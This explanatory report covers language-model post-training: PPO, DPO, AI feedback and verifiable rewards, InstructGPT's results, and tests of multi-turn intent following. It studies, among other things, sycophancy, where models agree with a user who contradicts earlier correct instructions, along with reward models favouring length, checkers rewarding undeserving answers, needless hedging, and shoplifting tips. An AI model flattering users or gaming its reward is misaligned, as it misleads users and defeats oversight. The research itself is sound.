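min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Take ε = 0.2 and a token that had a probability of 0.10. If its advantage is positive, raising the probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. If its advantage is negative, there is no gain from going below 0.08. Clipping limits how far the model moves on the evidence of one batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from its starting point over the whole of training.

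PPO takes a lot of memory and compute because the developer has to keep four large networks available (the model being trained, its frozen copy, the reward model and the value model) and generate new responses throughout training.

### DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid most of this machinery. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the formula for the ideal solution and solves it for the reward:

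r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

An ideally trained model therefore contains its own reward function. How highly a response was rewarded can be found from how much more likely training has made it. The term with Z(x) is still impossible to compute, but it depends only on the request, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which needs only the difference between two rewards for the same request.

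In the invented example with β = 1, the log of the ratio of new to old probability is 0.23 for response B and 1.23 for response C. The difference of 1 equals the difference between their rewards and implies a 73% chance that a person prefers C.

Substituting this expression into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

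The developer now adjusts the language model itself until its probabilities predict people's choices. Each update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate. DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, so it doesn't need a separate reward model or generate responses during training.

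DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so it can fall even when both become less likely. Suppose both start with a probability of 0.2, and training lowers the chosen one to 0.1 and the rejected one to 0.01. The loss goes down because the rejected response fell further, but the total probability of all other responses has risen from 0.6 to 0.89, and nobody has judged any of them. Lambert describes this effect as one possible reason why DPO can do worse than methods that score new responses during training.

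Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO performed at least as well as PPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert cites several later comparisons in which reinforcement learning performed slightly better. He thinks the choice among DPO and its variants matters much less than the starting model and the data, and he recommends that most people start with DPO-style training.

### AI judges and automatic checks

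With AI feedback, a language model compares responses in place of people. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) is the best-known early example. A model first criticised and revised its own responses according to a list of principles, and the developers used the revisions for instruction tuning. The model then wrote pairs of responses, and an AI judge picked the better one in each pair. Developers can train a reward model on these choices just as they would on human ones. People still write the principles and select the requests.

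Liu, Shi and Sun review evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost. But a model trained on AI feedback can inherit the errors of the AI that judges its outputs. GPT-4, for instance, tends to favour text that resembles its own, so a model trained on its choices may move towards GPT-4's style whether or not users like it. Many developers keep some human comparisons as a check.

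Some developers now build preference pairs without a judge. According to Lambert, two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were trained on pairs in which a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen response and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected one. Such data reflects the difference between a strong model and a weak one, which is only loosely connected to what any person prefers.

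In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check instead of a judge. In one of Clay and colleagues' tasks, a competition problem whose answer is 117, a response earned 1 if it ended with 117 and 0 otherwise. RLVR has no raters to disagree and no learned score to exploit, but the check can still reward responses that don't deserve it. In the film-quotation task, a model could have rambled until the quotation turned up, so Clay and colleagues penalized length.

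The main difficulty in RLVR is finding correct answers. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same problem and compares each one's reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need a value model. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average of zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Lambert notes that many developers turn off the KL penalty in RLVR.

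Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) relies on automatic checks, but a program can't check whether condolences are tactful or an explanation suits a beginner, so developers also use preference training. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, used about a million demonstrations, then about a million preference pairs, and finally RLVR on about 10,000 requests. The final training stage of DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, used automatic checks for reasoning problems and reward models for general requests.

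### Why comparisons might teach more than demonstrations

Choosing between two answers is usually easier than writing a good one. Many people who couldn't write a clear explanation of inflation can tell which of two explanations is clearer. Judges comparing responses can therefore reward one that is better than anything they would have written, whereas the writer's skill limits the quality of a demonstration. Liu, Shi and Sun add that qualities such as politeness, tone and creativity have no single correct response to imitate. Comparisons have this advantage only when judges can tell which response is better. If neither the judge nor the reward model detects a false statement, RLHF may well reinforce it.

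Comparisons also allow a model to do better than the average of its training data. If one demonstration in ten contains a certain mistake, a perfect imitator will make it in one response in ten. Rafailov and colleagues similarly argue that a model should know about a misconception that half of people believe, but shouldn't state it as true in half of its answers. Training on comparisons can make a mistake less frequent than it is in the data, as long as judges reliably prefer responses without it.

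Reinforcement learning from human feedback also targets bad answers more precisely. Instruction tuning lowers the probability of any response that differs from the reference, even a correct one. A reward model scores the response as a whole, so it doesn't penalize different wording in itself. It can score "The capital of France is Paris." as highly as "Paris." and give only "Lyon" a low score.

Finally, with PPO the model trains on its own outputs, including its mistakes, and gets a score for the results. In robotics and games, the usual argument for such training is that the learner discovers how to recover from its errors. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, doubt that this applies to language models, which can't delete a token once they have written it. But a model can still write a correction, and it can learn to avoid the mistakes it tends to make,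 so the objection only weakens the argument.

### The case that reinforcement learning adds nothing of its own

Swamy and colleagues also raise a more basic objection. The reward model learns about people's preferences only from the comparisons. No person has judged the new responses it scores during reinforcement learning, so its scores add no information about what people want. The reward model may even lose some of the information in the comparisons. It therefore seems that a developer could do just as well by training the language model directly on the comparisons, as DPO does.

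They proved that, under certain conditions, fitting a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning leads to the same model as maximising the likelihood of the comparisons directly. The main conditions are that the optimisation is perfect and that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of reward functions, where a language model's reward for a response is the log of the probability it gives to that response. Under these conditions, the reinforcement learning step only converts the reward model's scores into probabilities, which imply the same predictions about people's choices as the scores do.

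They also proved that if a developer treats each demonstration as the chosen response and the model's own output as the rejected one, the average update in the simplest version of this method is identical to that of ordinary instruction tuning. This is because a model's probabilities always add up to 1, so pushing down all its outputs in proportion to how often it writes them has no effect on average. Using the model's own outputs as bad examples therefore adds nothing unless someone or something judges which of them are bad.

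RLHF and DPO use the same comparisons, so their equivalence doesn't mean that demonstrations can replace comparisons. RLHF could improve on instruction tuning simply because comparisons contain information that demonstrations lack, even if reinforcement learning were no better than DPO at using that information.

In practice, though, the two ways of using comparisons gave different results when Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise text. One version used DPO on a fixed set of human comparisons. The other used the same comparisons to train a reward model, sampled 25 summaries for each text, and applied DPO to the summaries with the highest and lowest scores. Both started from the same instruction-tuned model and used the same settings and number of updates. GPT-4o, used as the judge, preferred the summaries from the version with the reward model. Training on the reward model's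 choices also improved a model that had already completed ordinary DPO, with no new human data.

The researchers tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of texts made almost no difference, though more samples should have helped if their effect was to make the optimisation easier. The benefit also persisted when all the comparisons came from a single model's summaries, which is evidence against the idea that it came from reward models being better at exploiting varied data. An ordinary reward model predicted held-out choices better than the reward implied by a DPO-trained model, even though both had the same starting point and data.

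Their own explanation is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one, for a network as well as for a person. Someone checking a route through a maze only has to see that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but someone finding a route has to know which way to turn at every junction. A network can therefore learn judging from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider models that do well under some simple reward function, while DPO searches through all the models the network could represent. On this account, the reward model adds no information but makes better use of a limited number of comparisons.

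If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. When they limited summaries to two words, the reward model improved the win rate (the share of comparisons that a model's summaries win) by only about one percentage point. In the second test, they replaced the preferences with a measure of how closely a summary's words matched those of a human-written one. To judge by that measure, a network needs the information in the human-written summary, and with that it could just write the summary out. The reward model brought no improvement in this test.

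The two-word result is the weaker evidence, because such short summaries may leave little room for one method to outperform another. The word-matching result is harder to dismiss on those grounds, since another round of ordinary DPO still raised the score slightly. Both tests involve one kind of task and one family of fairly small models. They also used only DPO updates, so they support scoring fresh responses with a reward model more than they support PPO in particular. If the explanation is right, the advantage should vanish with enough comparisons, but when Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of data, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points, even with the full set.

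## How much did each step improve replies in the InstructGPT experiment?

InstructGPT was the first broad test of instruction tuning and RLHF on the requests people send to a language model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built every version from the same pretrained GPT-3 models, so better pretraining can't explain why one version outperformed another of the same size.

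### The design

The OpenAI researchers used GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. After a screening test, they hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, who wrote demonstrations, ranked responses and later judged the finished models.

Most of the prompts came from the Playground, a web page where OpenAI's customers could try its models. Nearly half of these asked for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement, while 12% were general questions and 11% asked for ideas. Over 96% of the data was in English. No customer's prompts appeared in both the training and the test data.

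| Training data | Prompts | Written by labelers | Sent by customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | a demonstration for each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | a ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | nothing |

A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, so the reward model was trained on roughly ten times as many comparisons as there were prompts. A single reward model with 6 billion parameters scored the responses of all three model sizes. For the largest model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

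The experiment also tested GPT-3 with a helpful prompt, a set of examples placed before the customer's request. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good prompts, and the team kept the one whose replies got the highest reward-model score.

### The order of the results

Plain GPT-3 did worst. GPT-3 with the helpful prompt did better, SFT better still, and PPO best. The table shows how often labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to other models of that size.

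| Compared with | InstructGPT's win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% (± 3) |
| GPT-3 tuned on the T0 data | 79% (± 4) |
| GPT-3 tuned on the FLAN data | 78% (± 4) |
| GPT-3 after SFT | 73.4% (± 2) |
| GPT-3 with a helpful prompt | 71% (± 4) |

The helpful prompt took an hour or two to write and changed none of GPT-3's weights, but it closed about half the gap with InstructGPT on the Bradley-Terry scale, which turns win rates into differences between scores. InstructGPT's lead was about 1.7 without the prompt and 0.9 with it.

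The table also seems to put SFT slightly below the helpful prompt, although Ouyang and colleagues rank it above. The difference between 73.4% and 71% is within the margin of error, but adding and subtracting these win rates is a more general problem. SFT beat the FLAN-tuned model about 70% of the time, and InstructGPT beat SFT 73.4% of the time. If all the choices reflected a single scale of quality, InstructGPT should have beaten the FLAN-tuned model about 87% of the time, but it did so only 78% of the time. The order of the models is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how much of the improvement came from each step.

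In the best-known result, labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the helpful prompt. The small model is slightly smaller than GPT-2, though it had GPT-3's newer pretraining. Its advantage was that it more often did what the customer had asked, not that it had more knowledge. On SQuAD 2, a test of questions about a passage, it scored 45.5 without worked examples, while the large GPT-3 scored 64.3. But most of the requests didn't need the large model's extra knowledge, and a modest answer is more useful than a fluent continuation of the question.

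### What improved, and at which step

Labelers also answered specific questions about each reply. Compared with GPT-3, the PPO models more often attempted the right task and kept to explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs. They also made things up less often on closed tasks, such as summarization, where the reply should use only information in the prompt. The rate was 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3.

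The figures for SFT suggest that RLHF was not responsible for that last improvement. The first two rows below come from OpenAI's announcement and combine the three model sizes. The announcement gives a somewhat lower rate of made-up content for InstructGPT than the paper does. The other rows are automatic scores for the largest models.

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up content on closed tasks | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
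| Language suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| Toxicity score when asked to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |

The SFT model made up information least often, and InstructGPT did so more than twice as often. SFT also accounts for most of the gain in suitable language and nearly all of the fall in toxicity. TruthfulQA was the only measure on which almost all of the gain came after SFT.

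Reply length may partly explain why InstructGPT made up more than the SFT model. The demonstrations for labeler-written prompts averaged 38 tokens, and half had 18 or fewer, so the SFT model probably learned to reply briefly. A short summary has less room for invented details. The labelers' instructions may also matter, because OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. A reward model trained on their rankings could well give a full, useful-looking reply a high score despite an unsupported detail. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to SFT overall even though it made up more, so a higher win rate doesn't mean that a model improved in every respect.

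The TruthfulQA result needs more caution than the table suggests. The test has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. In the introduction to their original paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In the results section, which relies on human ratings, they called the improvements "small but significant". By those ratings, the smallest InstructGPT was slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, they changed "about twice as often" to "more often" and thanked two of the test's creators for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains.

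The automatic scores also show why truth alone is a poor target. When the prompt told models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, 85.2% of the large SFT model's answers counted as true, but only 20.6% were both true and informative, so the model avoided false statements mostly by saying very little.

InstructGPT also followed some kinds of requests that were rare in its training. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 wrote three more story requests, while InstructGPT wrote the story. InstructGPT answered a similar request in Swedish mostly in English. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, and InstructGPT gave an explanation that wasn't quite correct. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, and GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time, so the examples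 don't measure how often the training helped.

InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. It had trouble with several constraints at once, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it wrote that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging comes partly from their instructions to labelers to reward humility about what one knows, in which case PPO would have strengthened it.

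Following instructions more reliably also made the model easier to misuse. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, about equally toxic without that request, and much more toxic when the prompt asked for offensive text. OpenAI had not trained this version to refuse requests, and it also gave tips on shoplifting when asked.

### Why the FLAN and T0 data did worse

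OpenAI tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each of these two academic collections and kept the version of each model with the best reward-model score. Both models did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with the helpful prompt.

Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons why the models trained on academic data sets did worse. First, these data sets favour tasks that a program can easily grade, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, whereas open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, it is hard to make academic data sets as varied as real requests.

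InstructGPT beat the FLAN-tuned and T0-tuned models 78% and 79% of the time, but these win rates reflect its different demonstrations as well as RLHF. The SFT model, trained without PPO, already beat the FLAN-tuned model about 70% of the time and the T0-tuned model about 73% of the time. It did so with roughly one seventieth as many examples, so for a model meant to serve OpenAI's API customers, the choice of demonstrations mattered far more than their number.

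### The alignment tax

The training also made the models worse at some things. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", a loss of ability that comes with making a model behave as people want. The table gives scores for the largest models without worked examples in the prompt. DROP tests counting and arithmetic based on a passage, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a paragraph, and RTE tests whether it can tell if a conclusion follows from a text.

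| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2 (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 78.1% | 75.3% | 74.3% | 80.7% |
| RTE (accuracy) | 56.3% | 57.0% | 70.4% | 66.8% |

Some of these losses were already present after SFT, although people often attribute the tax to RLHF. Most of the loss on DROP came from SFT, while most of the loss in translation appeared with PPO. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) also found damage from instruction tuning alone. Tuning all of a model's weights degraded its knowledge, and its false statements contained many words from the tuning data.

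A model can score lower without having lost an ability, though. With worked examples in the prompt, the SFT model scored 35.9 on DROP, about the same as GPT-3's 35.3, so its lower score without examples seems to come mostly from the form of its answers. The scoring program compared each reply with a short reference answer, so a correct answer in a full sentence could lose points. The PPO model scored only 27.8 with examples, still well below GPT-3.

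OpenAI's partial remedy was to keep training on pretraining text during PPO. For every response the model wrote, it also trained on eight examples from GPT-3's pretraining data, using the usual next-token objective. A coefficient of 27.8 weighted this extra term. The researchers called the resulting model PPO-ptx, and this is usually the version they mean by InstructGPT.

Mixing in pretraining text recovered much of the loss on SQuAD 2 and translation, and it raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. The DROP score hardly recovered when the prompt had no examples, but it rose from 27.8 to 33.3 when the prompt included them. Labelers liked the replies about as much as before. Adding pretraining text carries a risk because it also contains the kinds of writing that the later training is meant to discourage.

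OpenAI also tried strengthening the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to where it started. On the smallest model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference, even a penalty 100 times the usual strength didn't fully restore the scores on DROP and SQuAD 2, and the reward fell considerably. A likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on replies to customers' prompts, so it doesn't directly protect abilities that those prompts don't use, such as translating a news sentence. Pretraining text covers a much wider range.

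### How well the experiment separates the steps

The comparison between GPT-3 and InstructGPT is strong evidence that post-training as a whole improved the replies. The comparison between SFT and PPO is weaker evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two versions also differed in several other ways.

The PPO version used far more human work than the SFT version. Both used demonstrations, but the PPO version also used rankings for 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues didn't train a version in which labelers spent that extra time writing more demonstrations, so the 73.4% win rate measures the value of the rankings and PPO together.

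They also didn't test the simpler method of picking the responses that labelers rated best and using them for more supervised training. OpenAI seems to have done this in its products. It said in its announcement that the InstructGPT models available to customers used a "similar but slightly different" training method. According to a comment on the online post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI later said that it used PPO to train text-davinci-003 but not text-davinci-002, which it trained on human demonstrations and on model responses that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. People who credited text-davinci-002's behaviour to reinforcement learning were therefore mistaken, although human ratings had shaped it.

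The prompts also differed between steps. Labelers wrote 89% of the SFT prompts, whereas customers wrote 80% of the reward model's prompts and all of the PPO and test prompts. Some of PPO's advantage may therefore come from training on prompts more like those in the test, and more demonstrations for customers' prompts could have reduced that advantage.

OpenAI chose the final models in ways that helped both SFT and PPO. It trained the SFT model for 16 passes through the data and selected the final version by its reward-model score. The reward model had learned from labelers' rankings, so the SFT model benefited a little from those rankings, even though it was meant to represent demonstrations alone. For PPO, the researchers chose the versions that people rated highest, which is closer to the final test.

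PPO also started from a different SFT model, one trained for only two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in, so the published comparison doesn't show the same model before and after PPO. This probably matters less than the extra data, since the researchers tried several starting models and found that PPO's results didn't depend much on the choice.

There is good evidence that InstructGPT's lead didn't depend on the style of the test prompts. Those prompts came from people using an earlier InstructGPT model, who had learned to write plain instructions. GPT-3's users more often wrote openings for it to continue, such as the first two names in a list of baby names. The researchers thought this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results didn't change significantly, though the larger InstructGPT models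 did slightly worse.

The people who judged the models had also supplied the training data, so InstructGPT could have won by learning their particular tastes. To check this, OpenAI hired other labelers who had produced none of the data and had not taken the screening test. These new labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones. The researchers also split the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by labelers in the group left out.

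Both checks suggest that the preferences were not unique to a few individuals. They can't show that a wider public would agree, because the new labelers came from the same two hiring companies and the five groups had all worked under OpenAI's instructions. Even within this fairly uniform workforce, two labelers agreed on only about 73% of comparisons, and OpenAI collected just one person's judgement for most comparisons.

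The labelers judged replies to requests that other people had sent, and had to infer what each person wanted from the text of the prompt alone. If a customer asked for a short product description, a labeler could judge its length and style, but not whether it suited the customer's shop. The win rates therefore measure how well a reply matched a labeler's reading of the request, which may differ from what the customer meant.

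## Do these steps make a model better at working out what the user means?

Instruction tuning and RLHF clearly make a model better at following instructions that a user spells out in one message. There is weaker evidence that they help when a request leaves something out or is spread over several messages, and preference training can make a model worse at judging when to check what the user meant.

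Working out what a user means involves several abilities, which researchers mostly test separately:

- Treating the text as a request, so that a question gets an answer and not more questions.
- Obeying stated constraints, such as a limit of 100 words.
- Inferring unstated constraints. If a user has mentioned a nut allergy, a dessert recipe for that user shouldn't contain nuts.
- Using the earlier conversation. A rule from the first message may still apply in the fifth, and a new detail may change an earlier answer.
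- Asking when a request is ambiguous, and not asking when it is clear.

Instruction tuning largely takes care of the first. The others are harder, and researchers disagree about whether success at them would amount to "understanding". *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) mentions critics who argue that a language model's text has no communicative intent behind it and no model of the reader's state of mind. Behavioural tests can measure how often a model's replies fit what a user wanted, and under which conditions they stop fitting, but they can't settle whether the model understands.

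### Constraints that the user states

IFEval, the most popular test of stated constraints, uses 25 kinds of constraint that a short program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. Strict scoring checks the reply as written. Loose scoring first removes things like an opening line or bold type, so a polite introduction doesn't make the reply fail.

Post-training makes a large difference on this test. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports loose scores of 35.7% for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, and 75.0% for Alibaba's post-trained version. On InFoBench, which has more open-ended requirements, the scores were much closer, at 74.8% and 78.1%. A likely reason is that a base model often keeps writing after its answer, which breaks rules about length and format, but the text can still meet a requirement about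 content.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that many models had learned to follow IFEval's 25 constraints but not constraints in general. Developers often generate training data for following constraints, and at least one company used IFEval's own list. The researchers therefore wrote 58 new constraints, such as keeping a ratio of two statements to every question, and attached them to unreleased requests from real users. On the resulting test, IFBench, leading models of early 2025 such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%.

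The results for the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 are given separately for each training step. The last column shows scores on AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares the model's replies to ordinary requests with those of a reference model.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| SFT and DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR (the released model) | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
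| SFT, DPO and RLVR on constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

DPO nearly tripled the AlpacaEval score but improved constraint following only somewhat. Rewarding the model directly for meeting constraints raised scores far more on IFBench, which tests constraints not used in training, but it made ordinary replies worse. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. Models trained this way tend to put the constraint ahead of the recipe, because the checking program doesn't test whether the recipe is usable.

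The gap between the two tests overstates how narrowly models had learned, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench. They also ran a smaller experiment that gives cleaner evidence, training a model on the same kinds of constraint as in the test but with different numbers, such as a maximum of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. This model consistently did worse than one trained on the test's range, so part of what a model learns is tied to the specific numbers it was trained on.

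### Information from earlier in the conversation

Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, tested memory and unstated constraints with 273 conversations of up to ten turns. In one, a user looking for an Italian restaurant mentions a girlfriend with nut allergies, and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her at home. The last message doesn't mention the allergies, so the model has to connect the request to the earlier message. Other conversations test whether a model still obeys a rule from the first message, or can return to an earlier version of a schedule after several edits.

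No program can check such replies, so a person wrote a yes-or-no question for each conversation, such as whether any recipe contains nuts. An AI judge answered that question from the final reply alone. Its verdicts matched those of experienced human raters 93% of the time. When the judge got the whole conversation and no specific question, agreement was only 36%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the six leading models, passing 41.4% of the conversations. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept a conversation only if at least three of the six models failed it, which by itself holds their average pass rate to about 50% or less, so these results don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use.

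*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) reports a better-controlled experiment that gave models the same request either all at once or in pieces. In one school mathematics problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, so he needs 5 hours. In the divided version, the user first asks only how long it will take until the boy is ready, then adds one fact per message. A model that answers before it is told about the melting will say 3 hours, and must then abandon that answer.

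The researchers divided 600 requests in this way, covering code, database queries, software commands, mathematics, table captions and summaries. An AI model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. They tested 15 models and ran each request ten times in each setting, for more than 200,000 conversations in total. Scores fell by an average of 39% across models and tasks when the request came in pieces. When models got all the pieces at once as a list, they kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the fall.

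Dividing the request across turns mainly made the models less consistent. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile for a given request) fell by 16%, while the gap between its better and worse runs (the 90th and 10th percentiles) grew by 112%. The models could often still do the task, but much depended on how the first few turns went. Setting the temperature to zero hardly helped. GPT-4o's gap was still around 30 points with the divided request, compared with 2.8 points with the full one.

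Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to propose a complete answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then hold on to that answer. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and neglected the middle ones. The two reasoning models in the experiment, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Their replies were 33% longer on average, and longer replies contained more assumptions.

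Repeating information recovered some of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 when it got the full request at once and 59.1 when it got the request in pieces over several messages. Its score rose to 65.3 when every message repeated all the earlier pieces, and to 76.6 when a final message restated everything. The second method is hard to use because there is no way to tell in advance which message will be the last. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, even splitting a request into two messages caused the problem, so users of such models were best off putting everything into one.

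The simulated user differs from a real one in ways that could bias the results in either direction. It always supplied every necessary fact eventually, which many people don't. But it did little else, whereas a person might object to a wrong answer. All the models had been through post-training, so the experiment can't show whether SFT, preference training or neither is responsible.

Later work found the same weakness in other models and tasks. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026) reported that all five models it tested did worse when requests were split into pieces. The drop was fairly large for database queries and software commands, and smallest for summaries. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the same problem with questions that require combining several facts. Letting the model search documents improved its answers, but every search method still did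 worse when the question came in pieces, partly because fragments of a question retrieve different documents.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) found a similar drop with real patients' questions. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on patients' opening questions and 59.0 on follow-ups, while GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2. This is weaker evidence about memory, because the follow-ups are different questions and may be harder.

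### Asking what the user meant

Shaikh and colleagues counted three kinds of message that people use to check or signal understanding: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and brief acknowledgements such as "I see". They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which one participant gave emotional support, taught English or asked for a charity donation. For each of that participant's turns, they gave ChatGPT 3.5 the conversation so far and had it write its own next message. GPT-4 then classified the messages.

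ChatGPT's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain one of these acts. The table shows how often the acts occurred in the emotional support conversations, and includes results for other models.

| Writer | Follow-up question | Acknowledgement | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 10.8% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 12.3% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
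| Mistral 7B after SFT | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Mistral 7B after SFT and DPO | 16.0% | 19.1% | 0.9% |

To find out which training step was responsible, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral and saved ten versions during each step. They measured whether each version used these acts at the same points in a conversation as people did. More SFT made no measurable difference. More DPO steadily reduced the agreement with people for all three acts, with correlations between the amount of DPO and agreement of −0.70 to −0.89.

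After DPO, Mistral asked fewer follow-up questions but gave more acknowledgements, and its clarifying questions were too rare to compare. It got worse mainly at choosing when to use these acts, so the result doesn't show that preference training stops models from checking what the user means. Results from a second set of models, based on Llama 7B and trained on human feedback, support that broader claim a little better. These models used the acts 7.0% less often after PPO and 12.1% less often after DPO, while their agreement with people about when to use them fell by about 40% in both cases.

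The preference data suggest a cause. In UltraFeedback, the collection used for Mistral, 13.8% of the preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. An AI model supplied those preferences, but a human judge has a similar reason to mark questions down. A judge comparing two single replies sees that one contains an answer and the other doesn't, but never sees the better answer that the question would have led to a turn later.

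Telling a model to ask more questions doesn't solve the problem. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed ChatGPT 3.5 to clarify and follow up, it asked a follow-up question in 42.3% of its messages, far more often than people did, but the timing of its questions improved only slightly.

These models date from 2023, but a small test by Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, suggests that the tendency to answer anyway has lasted. They wrote 91 prompts for which a direct answer is the wrong response because goals conflict, people reasonably disagree or necessary information is missing. Four models handled the difficulty well in only 13.7% of their replies, or 27.2% counting partial successes. In one failure, a model gave a precise date without settling which definition the date depended on. Bao and colleagues present the test as a demonstration, not an estimate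 of how often models fail, and only some of the prompts are about ambiguity.

### How a preference score departs from what the user wanted

A reward model learns whatever predicts judges' choices, including features that don't help the user, such as agreement. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, following Sharma and colleagues (2023), describe sycophancy as a model catering to human preferences by always agreeing with the user. In one of their conversations, a model has explained that an e-reader needs to be registered after it connects to Wi-Fi. The user later says that, with the Wi-Fi connected, the only thing left is to choose a book. Most leading models agreed, contradicting the earlier instructions. The user probably enjoyed that reply more than they would have enjoyed a correction, but they wanted a working e-reader, and it still had to be registered.

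Length is another such feature. Shaikh and colleagues cite Singhal and colleagues (2023) for the finding that preference training makes responses longer. A longer reply can look more thorough, and the extra reading is a small burden for a judge who doesn't have to use the reply. The added length may do more harm in a conversation, since Laban and Hayashi found that longer replies introduce more assumptions.

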